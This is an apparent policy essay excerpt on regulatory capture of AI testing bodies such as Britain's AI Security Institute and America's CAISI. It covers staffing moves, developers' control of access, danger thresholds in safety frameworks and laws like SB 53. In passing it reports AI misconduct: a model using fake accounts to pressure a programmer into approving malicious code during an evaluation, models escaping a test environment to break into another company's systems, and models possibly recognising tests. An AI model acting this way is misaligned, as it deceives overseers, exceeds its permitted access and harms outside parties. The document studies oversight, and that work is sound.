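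Not everyone who leaves a government testing post joins a developer. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

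These cases do not show how common such moves are. The institute's website describes more than 100 technical staff with experience in industry, universities and nonprofit laboratories, but does not give a number for each. A researcher could compile a count from public CVs, as Lucca and colleagues did for banking, although a few moves would change the percentages a lot in such a small organisation. Linking moves to decisions, as the patent study did, would also require records of who worked on which test. Researchers would find traded favours harder to detect because testers are anonymous, although anonymity also makes such trades more difficult.

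### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days he was replaced by Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

Accounts of what happened differ. Mitchell (2026) reports the Commerce Department's version in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, an article for the news site The Daily Signal. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, summarises the Washington Post's version.

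| | Commerce Department | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|
| **Burns's position** | Chosen as director and still in the onboarding process | Director |
| **What happened** | The department selected Fall instead | Officials asked Burns to resign |
| **Reason** | It had decided to move in a different direction | The White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic |

The accounts overlap more than they appear to, since a new director can still be onboarding in the first week. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* puts Burns's time in office at four days. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, implying that he had started, but a correction withdrew the statement. The accounts differ mainly on the reason. *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his exit to his ties to Anthropic, while the department praised Fall's scientific leadership and thanked Burns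 for his willingness to serve, but did not say why it had changed its mind.

The Post's explanation is plausible because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the removal. Khanna (2026) wrote that many people believed hostility towards Burns's former employer was the cause.

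A government could reasonably worry that a director would favour a company he had just left. It could have addressed that by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic's models, or by refusing to appoint anyone who had recently worked for any developer. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and neither account mentions that as a problem. If the Post is right, the administration was objecting to one company it disliked, and the episode is better described as political control than as a precaution against capture.

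Researchers who have worked at Anthropic now have reason to think that the American testing body is closed to them, while researchers from its rivals may have no such reason. This could make capture more likely. If the body recruited from only some developers, its staff would have more friends at those companies, and fewer of them would understand the other developers' models.

### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

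Recusal means that an official with a conflict of interest takes no part in decisions the conflict affects. In September 2026, Britain had a public dispute about recusal involving the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research, including some on AI, but does not test AI models. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had helped to build the task force that became the AI Security Institute.

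Matt Clifford joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America and planned to remain chair of ARIA. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, a government department had reviewed the arrangement, and Clifford would step back from any ARIA business in which a conflict could arise. ARIA was a paying customer of Anthropic, but ARIA's executives handled those dealings without him, with help from outside lawyers.

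On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026). She asked what would prevent commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. On September 7, five days after joining Anthropic, Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA. He said he did not want his new job to become a distraction, while The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. At the government's request he agreed to stay until November 6, again with safeguards.

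Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and no evidence suggests that the recusal plan allowed bias. The plan failed because members of Parliament did not trust it. They distrusted it partly because he would have worked for both organisations at once, and recusal does little about what a person already knows.

A testing body would find recusal harder than ARIA did. ARIA could buy software without its chair's involvement, and much of its research had nothing to do with Anthropic. A testing body has only about five frontier developers to examine. If Irving had to withdraw from all decisions about OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the institute would lose its chief scientist for a large part of its most important work. Recusal is more practical for junior testers, whom managers can assign to another company's model. Recusal could also be limited to a fixed period after someone leaves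 a developer, since old loyalties probably fade.

### Whether testers can do without industry staff

The usual reply to these worries is that a testing body closed to former industry staff would have no experts. Public bodies do struggle to keep skilled people. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with only 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. AI developers offer far more money than the British institute can pay, so it would find it hard to do without experienced people willing to take a pay cut.

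But not all the expertise comes from developers. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, studied at Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Former developer staff may be harder to replace on questions of how a company trains its models or whether its safety claims are credible, because outsiders have few ways to find out.

A ban on hiring from industry would also do little to stop officials favouring companies they hope to join, which is the problem with the best evidence. Patent examiners' favouritism came from the hope of future jobs in the industry and owed little to past ones, since the patent office recruits most examiners straight from university. Restrictions on later employment, such as a cooling-off period before an official may join a company, address this more directly. But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such restrictions can deter talented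 people from joining, and that the prospect of a private job may also make officials work harder. A long ban on returning to industry could deter AI testers who plan to work in government only for a short time.

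## Testers' reliance on developers for access, information and tools

Even testers who have never worked in the industry, and never will, would need the developer's help. The model they examine runs on the developer's computers, and the developer keeps secret most of what they might want to know about it. If the developer withholds something they need, the result may favour the company even though nobody at the testing body wanted that, which is how information capture usually works in AI testing.

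Poor access leads to false reassurance more often than false alarms. Testers who get a model to plan a cyberattack have found a real danger, however little the developer showed them. If they can't get it to do so, the model may be safe, or they may have lacked the means to find the problem.

### What testers need, and how its absence can mislead them

Testers need access to a model early enough for the developer to act on their findings. According to CEPA, a think tank, the British institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. If the institute had only received the model on launch day, the public would have been using it while testers were still looking for vulnerabilities.

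Testers also need enough time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnarounds. A rushed tester will probably drop the slowest work first, such as weeks-long trials of how much a model helps a novice, and keep the quick question-and-answer tests. The published results would then leave out the dangers that take longest to measure.

Testers need a version of a model without safeguards to measure what it can do. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a biology test on the public version may mostly measure how often it refuses. A model could score low and still have a dangerous ability that anyone could use after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model's weights. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists two private evaluators, METR and SecureBio, that have tested such versions.

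Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can withhold that text from testers. Without it, testers may be unable to tell a well-behaved model from one that has recognised a test. During an evaluation by a British institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better, which might be due to better training or to the models recognising the test. Their disagreement is slight evidence that the institute has not simply adopted Anthropic's view of its models.

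Information about training helps testers judge what a score means. A model that was trained on the test questions will do unusually well on them. This exaggerates the danger in a test of dangerous knowledge. In a test of safeguards it hides the danger, because the model may have learned to refuse only those particular requests. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that without the training data it is very hard to assess whether a model has unforeseen abilities, or whether the developer could have done more to prevent them.

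Computing capacity matters because some failures are rare. If each automated attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose one attempt in 2,000 exposes a flaw in a model. If the developer allows a tester 500 attempts, the tester has about a 22% chance of finding the flaw. With 10,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. Criminals with many accounts could make 10,000 attempts, so a tight limit on testers would make the model look safer than it is.

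Finally, testers need permission to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their secret information, usually under contracts the public rarely sees. Even occasional vetoes make the published reports unrepresentative. If half of 20 reports were unfavourable and developers blocked half of those, readers would see ten favourable reports and five unfavourable ones, and would think that a third of the models had problems when half did.

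### The refusals reported in 2024

In spring 2024 Politico reported that three companies had failed to share models with the British institute before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, named them in a newsletter as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had given access.

Anthropic released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. People at other companies mentioned leaks of trade secrets and slower launches.

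It is less clear that anyone broke a promise, because nobody published the text of the testing agreement that Rishi Sunak announced at Bletchley Park. One commenter on the newsletter suspected that there had been only a summit session on safety testing, with no specific commitments. Others replied that the companies had not denied a commitment when journalists asked about it. The Center for AI Safety then rewrote the newsletter's opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

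The vagueness helped the companies, because a tester can hardly accuse a developer of breaking terms that nobody wrote down. Officials who wanted to keep good relations with the companies also had little reason to make such accusations.

The British government said at the time that it planned "targeted, binding requirements" for frontier AI, but Britain still has no law requiring developers to submit models. Access improved anyway, and by January 2025 the institute had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before launch. Embarrassing coverage may have helped, or the companies may have solved the practical problems Clark had in mind. Either way, the institute gained access after the earlier refusals without a legal power to demand it, but the companies decided when to grant it.

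### The American request of September 2026

The next refusals involved the US government. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to selected American organisations, and the British institute did not get it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, but that overlooks the reports about Claude 3. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

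On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute would not be able to test these models.

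A senior American official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Yet in the week Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute tested OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been less strict than the official suggested. Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to be careful, since the government had restricted its models over the summer.

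Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Outsiders could not judge whether the American review was an adequate replacement, because its rules were secret. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that the White House would share its testing framework only with companies that might take part, and that Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those invited to review a draft.

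On October 11, about five weeks after Mythos 5.1 came out, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On October 12 Narayan was due to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, but the legal changes he planned to announce concerned reports of security breaches at critical infrastructure, not model testing.

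This episode was more political control than capture, because the pressure came from a government and the companies had no obvious commercial reason to exclude British testers. But it showed how little the institute could do when a developer had to choose between it and a more powerful government. A White House request, reported in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), was apparently enough for Anthropic.

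### Who builds the testing tools

A testing body that cannot write its own tests depends on others for them. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds evaluation systems for government and business, published DualChem, a benchmark (standardised test) for AI models that it had developed with CAISI. The two have been partners since February 2025 under a research agreement that lets government and private staff work together.

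The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions are ambiguous because the same process might produce a useful material or a dangerous one, unlike the plainly harmful requests in earlier benchmarks. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the questions right; the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

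CAISSI avoided some of the usual risks of using someone else's test. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the company kept the questions away from the models because models adapt to widely circulated tests. But Scale also has private customers, and Fenkell hopes to build more benchmarks for the government in other fields. A contractor that wants more work from officials, and perhaps from developers, has an interest in keeping both satisfied. And if Scale's experts misjudged how dangerous a question was, CAISSI would repeat the mistake unless its own chemists caught it.

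Britain's AI Security Institute supplies tools to others. Its *Fourth progress report* records that it released Inspect, its software for running tests, in 2024. Anyone can use or modify Inspect, and TIME found that it had become popular with businesses and other governments. In June 2026 the institute released more of the software behind its evaluations.

A tester that writes its own software does not have to accept a developer's way of running a test or scoring the answers. Officials can also repeat a company's internal tests more easily if the company uses Inspect for them. The institute can publish the software without helping developers prepare for its tests, because it can keep its most sensitive questions secret. However, if a developer and a government tester use the same software, they may share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separately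 built tests. The institute also still needs access to a model before it can test it with Inspect.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside testers much deeper access. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, independent testers who have access like an employee's and usually work in the company's offices. Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the two commitments to growing public and political pressure.

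METR had already tried the arrangement twice. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

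On the second visit, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If they had reported no further concerns, readers would have had little reason to feel reassured.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make such visits more useful. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. They could ask for anything else they needed, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for any refusal. They would work at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it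 was unfavourable. The evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

A senior employee responsible for safety would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, the worst cases would go to a government if nothing else had worked.

These terms deal with publication better than with access. The developer would still decide whether its reason for refusing a request was good enough, although the evaluators could describe the refusal in their next report. Complaints would go first to people at the company. Charnock and colleagues also suggest supervising evaluators to protect trade secrets, but supervision might show the developer what the evaluators were looking for. British officials had the same worry in 2023, when they insisted that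 companies keep no logs of the government's tests.

Kalkar and colleagues are more suspicious of embedding, which they think makes independent evaluation more vulnerable to capture because evaluators who work on a company's terms may come to see their task as the company does. Months in the same office would also give cultural capture time to develop. Charnock and colleagues reply in effect that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But American law gives those inspectors a right to enter, whereas AI evaluators need the company's permission.

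### Publication and the dismissed OpenAI researchers

According to Kalkar and colleagues, publishing the findings of embedded evaluators was already causing tension by November 2026. A separate dispute was about what a company's staff may tell these evaluators.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

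The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can employ someone to talk to an evaluator and still forbid that person to share certain facts. Which account is more accurate depends on what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

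The dismissals could weaken later evaluations even if OpenAI was within its rights. Embedded evaluators learn a lot by talking to staff, and people who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may say less. An evaluator would struggle to notice what employees had left out. Charnock and colleagues want the parties to agree on information-handling rules and legal protections before an assessment begins. This would help most if the rules also covered what employees were free to discuss.

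### Which dependencies a legal duty could remove

A testing law could require developers to provide much of the access, information and tools that they now provide voluntarily. It would do less to reduce testers' reliance on developers for knowledge, staff and honest answers.

| What testers need | What a law could require | What testers would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Submission a fixed time before release | The developer submitting the version it will actually release |
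| Enough time | A minimum review period | Having enough staff to use it |
| A version without safeguards | Delivery on request | Confidence that the developer has removed all of them |
| Internal reasoning | Full transcripts | The written reasoning reflecting how the model reached its answer |
| Training information | Documents and interviews | Knowing what to ask for |
| Computing capacity | A guaranteed allowance on the developer's servers | Their own budget for anything more |
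| Permission to publish | A right to publish, with narrow redactions | The developer's advice on which details are dangerous |
| Test methods | Money for the testers' own research | Outside specialists, at least at first |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce testers' dependence on invitations from developers, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies by law. A developer that disliked their questions could not end the visit, but it could answer slowly or answer only what they asked, and new officials might not notice.

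Brundage and colleagues grade assessments by four levels of assurance. The first, which they regard as the best of current practice, relies heavily on what the company says. The second draws on more of the company's secret information and looks at the company as a whole. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception by the developer, and they judge that neither the third nor the fourth is technically feasible yet. Until that changes, even a compulsory tester with good access would have to take some of a developer's answers on trust.

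A British law might also have made little difference in September 2026. Anthropic would have faced both a legal duty to hand over Mythos 5.1 and an American request to withhold it. It could have avoided the duty by keeping the model out of Britain, which is roughly what it did without such a law.

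## Who sets the danger thresholds and test methods

A tester with full access to a model still needs a way to decide how much danger is too much. At present, developers mostly decide this themselves. Their safety frameworks set risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards or a halt. Governments have begun to write these frameworks into law. If officials also adopt the developers' thresholds, they could measure every model accurately and still pass some that the public would want stopped.

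### How a framework defines a threshold

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a cyber threshold from the 2025 version of Meta's framework that has three parts. The first is an outcome to prevent, in which an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. The second describes how this might happen, such as an attacker using a model to steal a company's most valuable secrets far more cheaply than by hiring criminals. The third is an ability that would make the attack possible, which is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. Testers can measure that ability without waiting for a real attack.

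The threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the attack. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail to reduce the risk to "moderate" levels, a term it does not define.

Because Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", a Meta model that matched the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the British institute's 32-step network attack might not cross it if attackers could already use one of those models. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor's equally dangerous model lacked them. Thresholds that depend on competitors let one company's lower standards spread to the rest, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

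### How company wording reaches public rules

The frameworks began as voluntary promises. In spring 2024, around a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to check whether their models had reached them. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Stelling and colleagues assessed those frameworks. California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In the law's opening findings, the legislature said that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

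Anthropic also wrote a proposal for legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with six state bills, the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice. All nine call for developers to keep and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed, while milder ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

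METR (2025), the evaluator that has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, offers a template for developers writing a framework. The template draws mainly on the EU Code, and also on SB 53 and a survey of what companies' policies have in common. A developer that uses it may therefore comply with the law using wording that its competitors wrote first. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

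### California's SB 53

SB 53 sets the size of the disaster that developers must guard against, but developers decide which model abilities could cause it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for abilities that could pose such a risk.

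A violation can cost up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. The penalty gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its main safety policy. If California enforces that document, Anthropic is legally bound to less than it has promised voluntarily.

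A developer can also weaken its framework without the state's approval. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and from then on it has to follow only the weaker version. From January 2027, a state department must review each year whether SB 53's definitions cover the right models and companies, but the law does not require a similar review of the developers' thresholds.

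Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the reasoning behind this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had described the law as setting requirements whose details companies could fill in as they established best practices.

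A year after SB 53 passed, California still relied more on trusting AI developers than on checking them. Singer and colleagues write that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also had to decide how detailed developers' frameworks should be. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it from the final text. Developers now have to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough.

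Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since moved to AI companies or state government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-written the 2025 state report that first outlined "trust but verify", now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, now works at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' incident reports. These moves are weak evidence of bias because they came after the work on the report. But they do show that the people who advise on these rules, apply them and work for the companies they cover come from a small group.

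### The EU's risk tiers

The EU Code also lets developers set their own thresholds, but under more conditions. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. Its final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. A developer must also say which safeguards each tier requires, estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. It may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by these criteria.

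The requirement for an unreached tier forces developers to plan ahead, because once a model has passed the company's highest tier, the company must define another.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose how much risk to accept, but argues that setting the criteria in advance prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes much the same argument. The argument somewhat overstates the constraint, because developers that sign the Code can revise their frameworks. They must record how and why the framework changed in a changelog, and the new version must still be "state-of-the-art", but a developer with a plausible reason could raise a tier shortly before a launch.

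The AI Office would then have to judge the reason. It receives an unredacted copy of each framework and every update. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, accessing models and ordering recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the experts who led the drafting warned in 2025 that the office needed many more technical staff, and that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier. Officials who do not follow those developments would struggle to dispute a developer's account of why a tier had to change.

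### Tests that governments write

Officials depend less on developers' definitions when they write their own tests, as the British institute does, because they can choose which dangers to look for. The institute can report that a model completed the 32-step attack, but no British law sets a score at which the developer must delay a release. The developer makes that decision using its own framework.

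| | SB 53 | EU Code | British tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the dangers** | Legislators | The Code lists four; developers look for others | The institute |
| **Who sets the threshold** | The developer | The developer, within the Code's conditions | The developer, in its own framework |
| **Who writes the tests** | The developer | Mainly the developer, to the Code's standards | The institute |
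| **What happens if a developer loosens its threshold** | It publishes a justification | It explains the change to the AI Office | The test stays the same, but the developer may act on it later |

The FRONTIER Act is closer to California's approach than the other bills before Congress. Under the SAFE AI Act, government officials would set the standards and control both the test and its consequences.

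### What the frameworks commit developers to

Laws that enforce developers' frameworks can be only as strict as the frameworks themselves. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored 12 frameworks in an assessment first published in December 2025. They rated the frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they make decisions. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for each part, and two others reviewed them all for consistency.

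Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%, so companies lost many points by leaving out commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept. None stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability. This omission leaves a lot of room for discretion, because

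expected harm = probability × severity

OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Its definition is compatible with accepting a yearly chance of 1 in 100 that an event kills 1,000 people, which means ten expected deaths a year, or a chance of 1 in a million, which means one expected death every thousand years.

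The scores reflect what the frameworks promised, not how safely the companies behave. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether a threshold was at a sensible level, so a company could score well with a precise threshold that was far too high. The criteria were deliberately ambitious, with practices adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment ended.

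### Expertise or deference

Even a completely independent regulator would probably start with the definitions developers have already written, because nobody else has better ones. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model. They found no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risks. The EU Code tells developers to use state-of-the-art methods but doesn't specify which ones.

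Alternatively, officials may have accepted the developers' account of which risks matter and how much risk is tolerable. This would be information capture, and the developers' greater expertise would not excuse it. A developer's biologist may know better than any official what a model can do, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should be prepared to risk.

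The rules differ from the developers' frameworks in several places, which is evidence that the drafters did not defer entirely to developers. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas xAI's framework referred to more than 100 deaths and OpenAI's to thousands of casualties. SB 53 also excludes dangerous information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore cannot dismiss a risk under the law just because a competitor's model gives the same answers.

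The EU Code covers large-scale manipulation, which most of the frameworks left out. It also normally bars developers from delaying outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. All 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on promising not to interfere with such findings, so this rule cannot have come from their frameworks.

California's SB 53 looks more deferential on company management. It requires developers only to describe their own internal governance, even though seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Developers' superior technical knowledge cannot explain this leniency, because legislators need no knowledge of AI to require internal auditors and senior risk officers, which banks and nuclear operators have long used.

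Lobbying or political caution might explain it. California Assembly records from July 2025 list the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, among the bill's opponents. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so even legislators who wanted strong rules had a reason to settle for a law he would sign.

### Thresholds that changed after a model passed them

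The timing of changes could help show whether a public body is relying on developers' expertise or deferring to their interests. Suppose a model reaches a threshold, its developer loosens the threshold without giving a technical reason, and a public body then adopts the looser version. The developer's expertise would be a poor explanation for that decision. It would also help to know whether officials copied stricter revisions as readily as looser ones. Copying mostly looser revisions would suggest capture, because officials who simply trusted developers' expertise should copy both.

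The first part of this sequence seems to have happened at xAI. Its draft framework, published in February 2025, contained specific thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework that omitted them. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is fixing a bad threshold or backing away from a commitment.

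Google DeepMind also made its definitions less precise. An earlier version set a threshold for models that substantially accelerated AI research, for example by doubling its 2020–2024 pace. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues do not report that a DeepMind model had reached the old threshold. When Anthropic revised its framework in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it published extensive reasons that critics could at least dispute.

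None of these examples shows capture of a public body, because Stelling and colleagues studied company documents and did not trace whether regulators adopted the changes. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to follow their current frameworks, so a looser threshold takes legal effect without an official's approval. The law required the developers it covered to describe thresholds of some kind, but did not make xAI restore the ones it had removed. In California, the state's response to such changes would therefore be a better sign of deference than whether regulators adopt them. If the state never questioned a weak justification, that would suggest either deference or a lack of staff able to judge it.

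### Proposals for evaluation standards bodies

Independent researchers could take over some of the work of defining a good test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers mostly at the think tank RAND, proposes that a vetted group of independent researchers write and update standards for the EU. The group would sit within either the scientific panel of independent experts or the advisory forum, both created by the AI Act.

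The taskforce would promote four qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result reflects what the model did and not a flaw in the method. Rephrasing a question can change a model's score substantially, for example.
- **External validity:** the result predicts behaviour outside the test. Meta checked whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing its safeguards, which they could do cheaply.
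- **Reproducibility:** the same test gives consistent results under the same conditions.
- **Portability:** other institutions can easily run the test on their own systems.

Portability would especially help a government tester that wanted to check a developer's results itself. Paskov and colleagues also warn that fixed standards could do harm, partly because test questions leak into developers' training data. The taskforce would therefore have to keep revising its standards, which would require current information about models.

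The final EU Code, published the next year, requires the first three qualities but does not list portability among its requirements for rigorous tests. It repeats some of the paper's advice almost word for word, including on controlling for confounding variables. The Code may have drawn on the paper or on a common source, but in either case the developers were not the only ones supplying the wording.

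Better standards would make it harder for a developer to choose a test that its model was sure to pass. They would help less with setting thresholds, because a valid test can show that a model helps novices with 30% of the steps towards a weapon, but not whether 30% is too much. Jackson and colleagues describe methods for estimating the probability and severity of harm from such results. Someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined give almost no sign that developers consulted the public on this.

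## Testing bodies told both to promote AI and to police it

A body with a dual mandate must both promote an industry and police it. This makes it harder for its officials to decide how much risk the public should accept. The body can become lenient even if no company lobbies it, because its superiors may reward growth more than safety.

### How a dual mandate biases a tester

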